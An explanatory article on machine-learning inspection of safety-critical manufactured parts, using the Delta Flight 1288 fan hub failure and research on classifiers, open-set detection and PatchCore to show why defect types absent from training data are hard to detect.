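# Machine-Learning Inspection of Safety-Critical Parts and the Problem of Rare Defect Types

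## What machine inspection does and why some defects are missing from the data

Machine inspection uses cameras or other sensors, along with software, to find defects in manufactured parts. The software is now usually a machine-learning model, a program trained on example images rather than given rules by an engineer. Factories, engine repair shops and nuclear plants use these models to inspect parts whose failure can kill people. A defect type is a group of defects with a common cause and appearance, such as casting pores or fatigue cracks (cracks that grow a little with each cycle of load). Some of the types that matter most to safety have very few example images, and others have none.

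### From image to decision

An inspection begins with a physical step that makes the flaw visible. Scratches and dents need only a camera and suitable lighting, with a turntable or robot arm to bring every surface into view. Cracks too fine for a plain photograph need penetrant inspection. *Uncontained Engine Failure, Delta Air Lines Flight 1288* (1998), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the method. Workers clean the part, soak it in an oil that contains fluorescent dye, rinse off the excess and dust on a powder that draws the remaining dye out of any crack. Under ultraviolet light the crack glows green against dark purple. In a radiograph, or X-ray picture, a pore differs in brightness from the solid metal around it because it absorbs less radiation. In an ultrasonic scan, a probe sends high-frequency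 sound into the metal and records the echoes. Plotting the echoes by probe position and arrival time produces an image that a model can process like any other.

The model turns the image into a score that rises with the evidence for a defect. Many models score every pixel, which also shows where the defect is. Engineers set a threshold, and the system flags any part that scores above it. An inspector then usually examines the flagged spot and decides whether to pass, repair or scrap the part. This second look is important in penetrant inspection because most glowing spots are not cracks.

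A model cannot detect a defect that the physical step of the inspection did not reveal. For example, if water left in a crack keeps out the fluorescent oil, the crack does not glow and the photograph shows clean metal.

Training data are the images a model learns from. Test data are images kept out of training to measure how well the model works. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of defective parts that the system flags. The false-call rate is the share of good parts that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real defect. The base rate is the share of parts arriving for inspection that are defective. When the base rate is very low, even a small false-call rate can make most alarms false.

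A measured detection rate covers only the types of defect in the test data. Suppose a test set contains 200 pores, 50 scratches and no cracks, and the system flags 240 of the 250 defects. Its detection rate is 96% whether or not it can find cracks.

### Three situations behind the phrase "rare defect"

Some defect types are familiar but scarce. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* that good factories make few bad parts, so images collected from the line show almost entirely good ones. Public research collections make defects look more common than this. VisA, one of the collections in the survey, has 1,200 defective items among 10,821, or about one in nine, a rate no engine maker could tolerate. A Pratt & Whitney executive told the NTSB that no more than one in 1,000 of the company's JT8D-200 fan hubs should have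 even a minute crack after 20,000 flights. Factories also miss chances to collect images of defects. An operator who notices a bad part may scrap or rework it without photographing it, leaving only a line of text on a process sheet.

Engineers can describe other defect types but have no pictures of them. This is normal for a new design, which has no history of failure yet, and it can last for years. Before July 1996, Delta Air Lines had never found a crack in a -219 series fan hub, although its inspectors were trained to look for cracks and knew what one looked like on other parts. A model trained on Delta's own -219 hubs would have had no cracked example to learn from.

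Defect types that nobody has foreseen tend to come from faults in the manufacturing process. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Guidelines to Minimize Manufacturing Induced Anomalies in Critical Rotating Parts* (2006), which engine makers wrote with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, calls such faults "special cause events". Examples include a broken tool, a loss of coolant flow and metal chips packed into a hole. Operators notice the vast majority at once, but on rare occasions one leaves damage that nobody detects. The association says that machining within approved limits does not cause this damage. Its 2023 revision of the *Guidelines* warns that testing a sample of parts is unlikely to catch the damage, because the sample will probably not include an affected part. For the same reason, a hundred thousand images of normal production may include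 none that show the effects of a broken drill.

From here on, an unseen defect type means any type with no example in the training data, whether or not engineers know it exists. The distinction between describable and unforeseen defects still matters, because engineers can try to make or simulate a defect they can describe.

### Delta Flight 1288

On 6 July 1996, a Delta MD-88 was starting its take-off run at Pensacola, Florida, when the fan hub of its left engine broke apart. The fan hub is the titanium wheel that holds the large blades at the front of the engine. Pieces of the hub went through the rear cabin, killing two passengers and seriously injuring two others. The hub had completed 13,835 of its permitted 20,000 flight cycles.

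The NTSB traced the fracture to one of the 24 holes for the rods that join the hub to the next disk. Volvo, a supplier to Pratt & Whitney, had drilled the hole in Sweden in 1989 using a drill with internal coolant channels. Pratt & Whitney had approved the change to this type of drill the year before and classed it as "insignificant". The investigators concluded that the drill broke or began to break down, chips packed the hole, and coolant briefly did not reach one area of the wall. The titanium there reached at least 1,200°F (about 650°C) and formed a hard layer with tiny cracks.

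Pratt & Whitney's engineers had considered drilling damage, but they believed that later machining would remove it all if it took at least 0.25 mm of metal off the wall. Volvo removed about 0.47 mm, but the damage was about 0.61 mm deep, so some of it stayed in the finished hole. A fatigue crack began to grow from it almost as soon as the hub entered service. The defect was unforeseen even though the engineers had considered its cause, because they underestimated how deep the damage could go and so did not expect any to remain in a finished hole.

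After machining, the hub went through a blue etch inspection, a chemical treatment that colours titanium blue and leaves a different shade where the metal's structure is abnormal. Inspectors had six colour pictures, called templates, of rejectable conditions, two of which showed overheated metal. The inspector who examined this hub wrote on its process sheet that the hole had "manufacturing marks", but did not describe them further or record where in the hole they were. The note was in Swedish, and two Volvo employees later translated it as "machining marks" and "abrasive marks". Colleagues then checked the hole by eye. They accepted the marks because the part met every blue etch and visual criterion, the NTSB told the FAA in 1996.

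The NTSB concluded that blue etch could detect the damage, and that Volvo did not identify it as rejectable because the hole matched none of the templates. When investigators repeated the treatment on the broken hub, the damaged areas turned dark blue. This is good evidence, but the investigators already knew where to look, and they could not determine whether the colour or a difference in surface finish had prompted the inspector's note. Volvo's manager testified that the note was an observation about the surface and "not a blue etch indication". The note by itself was a weak warning, since six other hubs that the FAA recalled had similar notes and Pratt & Whitney found no cracks in any of them.

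Even with those reservations, the case shows that people who inspect against a fixed list of defects can fail in the same way as a model trained on one. If anything, the Volvo inspector had an advantage over such a model, because a person can record that something looks odd without being able to name it. The next inspectors could check the oddity only against their own list.

Pratt & Whitney added four templates after the accident. One shows a properly machined hole with even colour, so inspectors can compare a part with good metal as well as with known faults. The NTSB thought other rejectable conditions might still be unidentified, since templates are added only after someone finds the defect. The defect was also hard to make on purpose. Volvo drilled more than 300 test holes to reproduce it. Of the eight it reported drilling without coolant until the tool broke or failed, two had altered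 metal and one resembled the accident hub.

The accident resulted from a missed crack as well as the missing template. In October 1995, 1,142 cycles before the hub failed, Delta inspected it with penetrant and passed it. The crack was then about 35 mm long at the surface, and according to published reliability data, the chance of finding a crack of that size was above 95%. The NTSB named this miss first in its statement of probable cause, but could not determine whether poor cleaning and processing had hidden the crack or the inspector had overlooked it. One factor it considered was that the inspector could not recall ever finding a crack in a hub of this series. In the inspector's experience, glowing spots on these hubs had always been false alarms, which may have made a real one easier to dismiss. Rarity can therefore make human inspectors less reliable even for a defect type they all know.

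### How often manufacturing causes the damage

The 2006 *Guidelines*, drawing on a 1997 summary, attributed about 25% of recent rotor cracks and events to damage caused by manufacturing after the metal was forged into its rough shape. A 2017 summary, which the Aerospace Industries Association cites in its 2023 revision, puts the share at slightly under 30%. The association also reports that cracks and events from these causes fell significantly over the preceding decade, and credits better manufacturing methods. The two findings are compatible because a share can hold steady while the number of cases drops.

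Both percentages include familiar damage such as nicks and scratches and exclude damage that no one found, so they don't measure how often an unforeseen defect type appears. They do show that a process that worked correctly on the previous thousand parts can still produce a dangerous one. The association therefore does not rely only on inspecting the finished part. It considers monitoring the machining itself the best current way to detect a special cause event, ideally with a monitor that stops the machine before the damage occurs.

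### Where AI inspection is in use

Engine makers now use AI mainly to assist people with borescope inspection, in which an inspector passes a thin camera probe into an assembled engine. Pratt & Whitney (2026) announced in July that it was acquiring Aiir Innovations, an Amsterdam company whose software analyses borescope video. Pratt & Whitney had already used the software on its V2500 airliner engine and had recently completed pilots on two others, the GTF and the F135, according to Aviation Business News' *Pratt & Whitney acquires Aiir Innovations to scale AI engine inspections*. The Hartford Business Journal adds that the software adapts to inspectors' feedback. That should help with defects the inspectors recognise, but it could also teach the model to miss the defects they miss. If Volvo's 1989 verdict had gone into such a system, the damaged hole would have counted as an example of good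 metal.

In April, GE Aerospace (2026) and Waygate Technologies, which makes borescopes, announced automated inspection templates for the GEnx engine. The templates guide and standardise an inspection and are unrelated to Volvo's pictures. An earlier product of the partnership flags defects in the compressor, and Alhart (2024), in *GE Aerospace, Waygate Technologies to Deliver new AI-assisted Commercial Jet Engine Borescope*, reported that its recall had risen by 33.6% and its precision by 13.5% over the previous version. The announcement gives no starting values, and it presents the gain in precision as a cut of more than 13% in false alerts, which does not follow from higher precision. For example, if the old version found 60 of 100 defects and raised 60 false alerts, and both rises are relative, the new version finds 80 defects and raises about 61 false alerts.

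GE has also compared machines with people at penetrant inspection, the task at which Delta's shop failed in 1995. Aviation Week's *GE Accelerates Aftermarket Technology* reports more than 85% accuracy for a camera with machine learning, against around 70% for a human inspector. These are company figures, given without a definition of "accuracy". The word usually means the share of all parts judged correctly, which counts both missed defects and false calls as errors. If one part in 1,000 is defective, a system that passes everything is 99.9% accurate. Under that definition, a score of 85% would mean either that GE's test set had a far higher share of defective parts than a real shop handles, or that the system wrongly flagged roughly 15% of good parts. If GE instead meant the detection rate, the machine missed up to 15% of the flaws and the people about 30%, and the number of false calls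 is unknown.

A buyer or regulator would want to know which of these it was, and which defect types and crack sizes were in the comparison. A 15-point lead on familiar cracks would be useful, but it would not show how either the machine or the inspector would have classified the hole in the Pensacola hub.

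## Training on labelled defects and what happens when a new type appears

The most familiar way to build an inspection model is to train a network on images that people have labelled as good or as showing a named type of defect. The resulting model, called a defect classifier, can output only labels from its training data. If it was trained only on images of pores, scratches and good metal, it must classify a crack as one of those three.

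### How a classifier divides up the images

A classifier reduces each image to a set of numbers called features, which respond to things like dark spots or thin lines. It combines the features into one raw score for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the raw score for label i, pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to that label, and n is the number of labels. The penalty for each training image is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, and training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. Every training image has one of the n labels, so training never penalises the model for how it treats an image that fits none of them.

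A hypothetical classifier has three labels, "good", "pore" and "scratch", and two features. The spot feature measures how strongly the image shows a dark round spot, and the line feature measures how strongly it shows a thin bright line. Both are about 0 on good metal, while the spot feature is about 1 on a typical pore and the line feature is about 1 on a typical scratch. After training, the raw score is always 5 for "good", 10 times the spot feature for "pore" and 10 times the line feature for "scratch".

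| Image | Spot, line | Raw scores (good, pore, scratch) | Label and probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good metal | 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0 | Good, 98.7% |
| Typical pore | 1, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | Pore, 99.3% |
| Discoloured patch (new type) | 0.05, 0.1 | 5, 0.5, 1 | Good, 97.1% |
| Very dark inclusion (new type) | 2, 0 | 5, 20, 0 | Pore, over 99.99% |

The discoloured patch is like the overheated titanium in the Pensacola hub. The model has no feature for colour, because colour did not help to separate the training groups. The boundary between "good" and "pore" is at 0.5 on the spot feature, and the boundary for scratches is at 0.5 on the line feature. The model therefore labels an image "good" whenever both features are below 0.5, whatever else the image shows, so "good" in a classifier like this one means "no sign of a known defect".

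The model mislabels the inclusion, a speck of foreign material, but still raises an alarm. Its confidence is high even though the inclusion is twice as far along the spot feature as a typical pore, because softmax confidence grows with distance from the boundary, not with resemblance to the training images. Softmax also depends only on the differences between raw scores. Subtracting 20 from all three scores for the good part leaves its probability at 98.7%, so a part that fits every label badly can get the same probability as one that fits "good" well.

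Low confidence can help identify images whose labels need checking. Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, reviewed 635 images of gearbox parts on which a model's top probability fell below 0.75 and changed 106 of the labels. These images were of familiar kinds but lay near a boundary. A factory could also send its low-confidence images to an inspector, but this would miss the discoloured patch, which the model classified with 97% confidence. Adding a label called "other defect" would not help much either, since the model would need examples of it and would then learn a boundary around those examples.

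### The Oak Ridge ultrasonic tests

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has tested classifiers on ultrasonic scans of welds for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US nuclear plants. The two main kinds of artificial flaw in the test pieces are saw cuts, which are straight machined slots, and thermal fatigue cracks, which technicians grow by repeatedly heating and cooling the metal. The thermal fatigue cracks are closer to natural cracks. The network labels one cross-section of the metal at a time as flaw or non-flaw. A single long flaw appears in dozens of these images, so the rates below are shares of images, not flaws.

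The starkest result comes from *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, a slide deck from two government laboratories, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) took a network trained on saw cuts in a stainless-steel plate and tested it on a pipe section with three thermal fatigue cracks. It labelled all 480 images as non-flaw, including the 128 that showed a crack. Its accuracy was still 73%, because the other 352 images showed no crack.

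The slide deck alone does not show whether the network failed because the flaw type was new. The shape of the part also changed, from a plate 73 mm thick to a pipe wall about 39 mm thick, and the probe may have changed as well, since labels on the slide mention two kinds of ultrasonic probe.

A longer series of tests on the same pieces gives a better idea. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023), in *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, trained the same kind of network on one piece at a time and tested it on others:

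| Training flaws | Test flaws | Flaw images flagged | Good images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saw cuts, thick plate | Saw cuts, thinner plate | 83% | 5% |
| Saw cuts, thick plate | Saw cuts and cracks, whole pipe | 89% | 14% |
| Saw cuts, thick plate | Cracks, pipe section | 31% | 8% |
| Saw cuts, thick plate | Notches and cracks, weld joining different metals | 2% | 0% |
| Cracks, whole pipe | Saw cuts, same pipe | 92% | 11% |
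| Cracks, whole pipe | Cracks, pipe section | 0% | 0% |
| Cracks, pipe section | Saw cuts and cracks, whole pipe | 0% | 0% |
| Cracks, pipe section | Saw cuts, thinner plate | 100% | 99% |

The network trained on the thick plate had no thermal fatigue cracks in its training data, yet it flagged between 83% and 100% of the images of each crack in the whole pipe. In these tests, a new part reduced detection far more than a new flaw type did. The network trained on the whole pipe's cracks flagged 92% of the images of saw cuts, a new flaw type, in the same pipe, but none of the crack images in the pipe section, which was a new part.

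Sun and colleagues warn that images from one test piece share features, which probably inflates the 92%. The tests also provide little evidence about defects that look truly different, such as a cluster of pores, because saw cuts and cracks seem to produce similar echoes.

Sun and colleagues say the pipe section was hard partly because its cracks lay on the far side of the weld from the probe, where sound has to pass through the weld metal and comes back weaker and noisier. They also mention small flaw size, which fits less well because the deepest of the three cracks, which went through 66% of the wall, had the lowest detection rate, 16%. Adding the thinner plate's saw cuts to the training data raised detection on the pipe section from 31% to 95%, but false calls rose from 8% to 50%.

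A change in image preparation or equipment can also leave a network with zero detections and zero false calls, even when the flaw type stays the same. Sun and colleagues' network, trained on the thick plate, flagged 83% of the saw-cut images from the thinner plate, but it flagged none when they didn't crop surface noise out of the test images. Switching to a different kind of probe had the same effect.

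The result of 0 out of 128 is therefore good evidence that a classifier can give a whole batch of unfamiliar images the same label, but poor evidence about new flaw types in particular. The label is not always "good", since the network in the last row of the table flagged nearly everything. An operator would notice that within minutes, but when a network flags nothing, its output looks the same as it would for a run of good parts. Sun and colleagues note that a network "will provide a result when given an input", and that in the field nobody knows the true label to compare it with.

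The slide deck also has a better result on the whole pipe. Elen and colleagues list three models, and if their results are in the same order, the classifier trained on the plate flagged 262 of 270 flaw images with no false calls on 327 good ones. An anomaly detector, which learns what good metal looks like, missed only one flaw image but flagged 183 of the good ones. A third method, which groups images without using labels, made no errors. In the 2023 report, a classifier trained on the same plate and tested on the same pipe had 89% detection and 14% false calls, so the classifier's results evidently depend on the set-up.

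Later work supports the view that those details matter. In *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of classifier on compact measurements taken from the echoes, using about 500 labelled samples from one weld specimen at a time, and tested them on three others. They report good performance across specimens once they had settled on a careful preparation procedure. In *Classification of Ultrasonic B-Scan Images from Welding Defects*, Sun, Jacob and Ramuhalli (2024) found that models trained on saw cuts did well on both saw cuts and cracks, while models trained on cracks did poorly on both, even though the cracks were more realistic.

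### Unseen gearbox parts

Bauer and colleagues tested the same problem with ordinary photographs. Remanufacturers take worn products apart and must decide which components are fit to use again. The team photographed 46 components from two car gearboxes, cut the pictures into 15,588 small patches and labelled each as acceptable or not. The defects included pitting, scoring, corrosion and notches.

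They then divided the images into training and test data in several ways. With a random division, every network they trained in full scored above 96% on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. In the hardest division, the test images came from a category of component absent from training, such as the toothed collars that lock a gear to its shaft. Average F1 scores fell to between 63% and 71%, with no major differences between the models, which included large ones pretrained on huge image collections.

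A score in that range can be worse than it sounds. If half of the test images are defective, a system that flags every image has an F1 of 67% for the defective class, with a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%. As at Oak Ridge, the part changed along with the defects, so the drop cannot all be due to new defects. But the comparison does show that a random split of the images, which is the easiest to make, can hide a loss of 25 points or more. Bauer and colleagues also report that adding a training term that acts on the features the network extracts improves results on unseen components.

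### Learning from known defects without a fixed list of labels

Open-set supervised detection trains a model on many good parts and a few known defects, often ten or fewer. It aims to give a high anomaly score to any defect, including types absent from the training data. The model outputs this single score instead of choosing between named defect types.

An influential early method is the deviation network, or DevNet, which Pang, Shen and van den Hengel introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2019). It works as follows:

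1. A network φ turns each input x directly into one number, φ(x).
2. The method draws several thousand reference scores from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. It measures how far the input's score lies from the reference scores: dev(x) = (φ(x) − μ) / σ.
4. For a good part the penalty is |dev(x)|, which pulls the score towards the middle of the bell curve. For a known defect it is max(0, a − dev(x)), with a usually set to 5, which pushes the score at least five standard deviations above the middle.

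If μ is 0 and σ is 1, the loss is 0.3 for a good part that scores 0.3, 3 for a known defect that scores 2, and 0 for a known defect that scores 6. The image version, in *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2021), scores small patches and averages only the highest scores, so that a large area of good metal does not hide a small flaw.

DevNet has no fixed list of defect names, but its penalty takes no account of defects missing from the training data, so the network can satisfy every term by learning what the ten known examples look like. Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, show this on photographs of tiles. DevNet separated the known defects from good tiles well but mixed the unseen ones in with the good tiles, and did worse on them than a detector trained only on good tiles. They also point out that a colour stain on leather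 has very little in common with a fold or a cut.

Their own method, DRA, splits the job between four small networks, called heads, which share one feature extractor:

- The seen head learns from the known defects. It scores patches and averages the top 10%.
- The pseudo head learns from imitations. On industrial images, the method takes a random rectangle from a good image, alters its colours and pastes it back in another place.
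- The residual head looks at differences. It averages the features of five good reference images, subtracts the features of the test image and scores what is left.
- The normality head judges the image as a whole and gives a high score to good parts.

The final anomaly score is the sum of the first three minus the fourth. An unseen defect that does not resemble the known ones can still get a high score if it resembles a pasted patch or differs enough from the reference images. This design is an improvement, but it does not guarantee that new defects will be detected. The residual head learns which differences count as defects from the same known and pasted examples, so a new defect that produces another kind of difference may still score low.

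### Training on one type and testing on the others

Researchers test these methods in two ways. In the general protocol, the training defects are a random sample of all the types, so most test defects belong to types the model has seen. In the hard protocol, all the training defects come from one type, and researchers measure how well the model detects the others. Before approval, a builder can run a milder version of the hard protocol by withholding each known type from training in turn and testing the model on it.

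The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

Successors to DRA have concentrated on describing good parts better. DPDL, from *Distribution Prototype Diffusion Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025), learns a set of prototypes for good parts, then moves good samples towards them and pushes defects away. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, object that DPDL assumes in effect one kind of good part, so it raises false alarms on good parts that look unusual. Their method, MPFM, allows for several kinds, which would suit a factory where, say, two machines leave different but equally acceptable finishes. Wang and colleagues report that MPFM outperforms earlier methods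 on a range of benchmarks.

Rankings like this can depend on how the methods are tested. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* that most earlier teams working on video chose when to stop training by looking at the test results. When Yao and colleagues used the last training step for every method, one of the oldest and simplest methods ranked first.

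### How far the gain from known defects holds

Yao and colleagues ran more than 700,000 experiments with 36 algorithms on 61 datasets. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector. On image data, labelled examples helped greatly when the training and test anomalies were of the same types. The median for methods that use no labels was 0.36, while DevNet reached 0.46 with labels on 1% of the training anomalies, 0.69 with 10% and 0.80 with all of them.

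The advantage over ordinary classifiers is narrower. On tabular data with 1% of anomalies labelled, DevNet scored 0.555, compared with 0.521 for CatBoost, a standard classifier built from decision trees. With 10% labelled, CatBoost scored 0.715 and DevNet 0.666.

Yao and colleagues then replaced an increasing share of the test anomalies with unseen types. When the known types were easy to tell from normal data and the unseen ones were subtle, DevNet and similar specialised methods scored highest if every test anomaly was of a known type. Their scores dropped sharply as unseen types were added, and at moderate proportions they fell below those of CatBoost and foundation models for tables, which are general models pretrained on many tables. When the known types were subtle, the specialised methods never scored highest.

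Part of that drop comes from the design of the test, since subtle anomalies are harder for any method. The change in ranking is more informative, because every method was tested on the same anomalies. It also complicates the case against classifiers, since an ordinary classifier did better on new types than a method designed for anomalies.

In one example using data on metal nuts, half of the test anomalies were of types not seen in training. DevNet gave high scores to the known defects and scores near zero to the unseen ones, even when these lay close to known defects in the feature space. It missed them confidently, as the hypothetical classifier did earlier, although DevNet has no softmax. LimiX, one of the foundation models, detected both groups. GANomaly, which learns only from normal data, also detected both, but with low scores and many false alarms.

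Results on real machine parts support the same conclusion. For *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scanned washers, pins, screws and nuts from production lines to build a dataset called Open-Industry. It has 1,500 scans of good parts and 900 of parts with one of five kinds of defect, such as scratches and dents. The defects affect an average of only 1.2% of the points in a scan. The researchers trained models on good parts and a few examples of some defect types, and tested them on the remaining types.

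With five known defect examples, two versions of DevNet averaged 57% and 65% AUROC, and two versions of DRA averaged 64% and 67%. Liang and colleagues adapted both methods from images to 3D scans themselves, so a specialist might get higher scores. Their own method, Open3D-AD, reached 84%, which means it still ranks a good part as more anomalous than a defective one in about one comparison out of six.

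Open3D-AD keeps two stores of features, one from good parts and one from known and simulated defects. A point on a new part scores high if it is far from everything in the good store, and the score rises a little more if it is close to something in the defect store. The part takes the score of its worst point. Liang and colleagues built the method up in stages, which makes it possible to see where the 84% comes from:

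| Version, with five known examples | AUROC on unseen types |
| --- | --- |
| Good parts only | 83.1% |
| Known defects and a larger good store added | 83.2% |
| Simulated defects added | 83.2% |
| Stored defect features that resemble good parts removed | 84.4% |

Adding known defects gained 0.1 points, less than the variation between repeated runs, and the whole defect store gained 1.3 points. Going from five known examples to ten lowered the average to 82.7%, although the method became better at locating the defect on the part.

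*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), a study of anomalies in networks of linked records, offers an explanation that fits these numbers. In its account, a detector trained on one kind of anomaly can recognise a new kind only as a departure from normal. Ten photographs of porosity give a builder good reason to expect the model to find porosity, but they add little to its chance of finding a damaged drill hole. That chance depends mostly on how well the model has learned what a sound hole looks like.

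## Training only on good parts

Nearly all of Open3D-AD's performance on unseen defect types came from its store of features from good parts. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, an anomaly detector that uses only such a store. Researchers still compare newer detectors with PatchCore, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

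### PatchCore step by step

PatchCore starts from a network that someone else has already trained, usually WideResNet-50. This network learned to sort the everyday photographs in a collection called ImageNet into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. In the process it acquired features that respond to edges, textures and colours, which are useful for inspecting metal too. PatchCore never changes the network's weights. It works as follows:

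1. Each image of a good part passes through the network, and PatchCore reads the features from the middle layers. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, these form a grid of 28 × 28 positions, so the image becomes 784 lists of numbers, or vectors, one for each small patch. The last layers would be less useful, because they specialise in ImageNet's categories and keep little information about location.
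2. PatchCore averages the features at each position with those of the eight positions around it, so that each vector includes some context.
3. The vectors from all the good images go into one set, the memory bank. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), 200 to 300 training images produce some 200,000 vectors.
4. PatchCore shrinks the bank. It keeps one vector, then adds whichever vector is farthest from those already kept, and repeats this until the bank reaches its target size. Near-duplicates drop out and unusual good patches stay in.
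5. A new image goes through the first two steps. PatchCore finds the distance from each of its patch vectors to the nearest vector in the bank. The largest of these distances is the score for the whole image.

As a formula, the score of image x is

s(x) = maxₚ minₘ ‖p − m‖

where p runs over the patch vectors of x, m runs over the vectors in the bank, and ‖p − m‖ is the straight-line distance between the two (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). The full method also raises the score if the nearest stored vector is itself isolated, since the patch then resembles something rare even among good parts. The individual patch distances form a map that shows where the defect is.

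A real patch vector has more than a thousand numbers. Suppose instead that it has two, one for roughness and one for discolouration, and that the good training parts produced only six vectors:

- smooth metal at (0, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2)
- the edge of a drilled hole at (4, 0) and (4, 0.2)
- an acceptable tool mark at (2, 1)

The bank has room for three. Starting from (0, 0), the farthest vector is (4, 0.2). The tool mark is then farthest from both, so it takes the last place. Each vector that PatchCore discards is within 0.2 of one that it keeps. Four new parts arrive:

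| New part | Patch farthest from the bank | Nearest stored vector | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good part | Tool mark, (2.1, 0.8) | (2, 1) | 0.22 |
| Overheated hole wall | Smooth but discoloured metal, (0, 2.4) | (0, 0) | 2.40 |
| Hairline crack | Almost smooth metal, (0.2, 0.1) | (0, 0) | 0.22 |
| Hole never drilled | Smooth metal, (0.1, 0.1) | (0, 0) | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.5, PatchCore flags the overheated hole, although no training image showed anything like it. The classifier in the previous section had no colour feature and passed a similar patch. PatchCore has one because its network needed it for photographs. However, PatchCore misses the other two defects. The crack scores the same as the good part, and the part with no hole scores lower.

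Roth and colleagues found that shrinking the bank to 1% of its vectors reduced accuracy only slightly and cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds. Choosing the same number of vectors at random worked less well, because it can leave out whole kinds of good patch.

### Why it can flag a defect nobody foresaw

The best-known results for PatchCore come from MVTec AD, a public image collection from the German machine-vision company MVTec. It has 5,354 images of ten objects and five textures, with 73 types of defect, according to *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023), a survey of anomaly detection in images and video. The training images show only good items, so all 73 defect types are new at test time.

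PatchCore reached an average AUROC of 99.1%, and a combination of three networks working on larger images reached 99.6%. At the threshold that gave the best F1 score, PatchCore misjudged 42 of the 1,725 test images, 23 of them defective. Roth and colleagues needed the test labels to find that threshold, so a factory without examples of the defects could not set it this way and would probably make more errors.

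These results are possible because the score uses no information about known defects, so it does not inherently favor familiar types over new ones. The method relies on one assumption, that a defect moves the features of at least one patch further from the stored vectors than ordinary variation moves those of good parts. Ordinary variation is anything that differs between acceptable parts, such as tool marks, dust and small changes in position.

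The score is the largest of 784 distances, so ordinary variation in a single patch of a good part is enough to cause a false call. If one good patch in 1,000 were beyond the threshold, and patches varied independently, 54% of good images would contain at least one such patch. Neighbouring patches tend to vary together, so the real share would be lower, but the threshold still has to be well above the typical patch's distance. False calls can be very common, as with the anomaly detector in the Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest slides, which flagged more than half of the good images.

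Straight-line distance is also a crude measure of how unusual a change is. If good parts vary widely in roughness but hardly at all in colour, a small change of colour is more suspicious than an equal change of roughness. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026) adapts PatchCore to measure distance relative to how much good parts vary in each direction, and accounts for features that vary together. On images from the inspection of pharmaceutical ampoules and vials, it raised average AUROC from 98.1% to 98.6%. The gain is small, but the result shows that methods of this kind can do well on real production images.

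Another limit is that the pretrained network may not respond to the defect. Roth and colleagues call this the main restriction on where PatchCore will work. For example, features learned from photographs of dogs and cars may not respond to a slight delay in an ultrasonic echo.

### Reconstruction and student-teacher methods

A reconstruction method trains a network to reproduce images of good parts after passing them through a bottleneck, a narrow stage that cannot carry all the detail. An image's score is the difference between the input and the output. Because the network was trained only on good parts, it should reproduce a scratch badly and so give the scratched part a higher score.

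Sometimes the network reproduces a scratch well, and the difference between the original image and its reconstruction disappears. *SwinAD* (Ninh, Thai and colleagues, 2026) explains that recent methods reduce this problem by reconstructing the features of a pretrained network instead of the pixels. Dinomaly, for example, also randomly switches off part of the signal in its bottleneck, which makes it harder for the network to copy its input. The change from pixels to features improved detection considerably. GANomaly, an early reconstruction method, averages 76% AUROC on MVTec AD in Roth and colleagues' comparison.

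INP-Former takes its description of normal appearance partly from the image under inspection. It condenses the image's features into six prototypes and rebuilds the features using them. This relies on most of a defective part still being good, so that the prototypes describe good metal and cannot reproduce the flaw.

Student-teacher methods train a student network to match the outputs of a pretrained teacher network on good parts. The student has not been trained on unfamiliar patches, so its outputs there should differ from the teacher's, and the size of the difference is the score. EfficientAD uses small networks to make this fast and adds a branch that analyses the whole image.

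Student-teacher methods rely on much the same assumption as PatchCore. If a student matches its teacher as closely on a cracked patch as on a clean one, the crack gets a low anomaly score.

### MVTec AD 2

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leading methods on older collections were often within one percentage point of each other. It introduces a collection of more than 8,000 images of cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Some of the objects are transparent, shiny or piled on top of one another, and some of the defects are extremely small. Each type of object appears under at least four kinds of lighting. MVTec keeps the labels for part of the test data secret and scores submissions on its own server, which makes it hard to tune a method to the answers.

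Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, trained the same model on MVTec AD and MVTec AD 2. Its average AUROC was 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on the public test images of MVTec AD 2. In the second collection, its AUROC was 52% for cans, which is close to guessing, and 46% for wall plugs.

Changed lighting explains only a little of this drop, because the average was just 68% even under regular lighting. These figures are rough, since each object had at most 12 good images per lighting condition.

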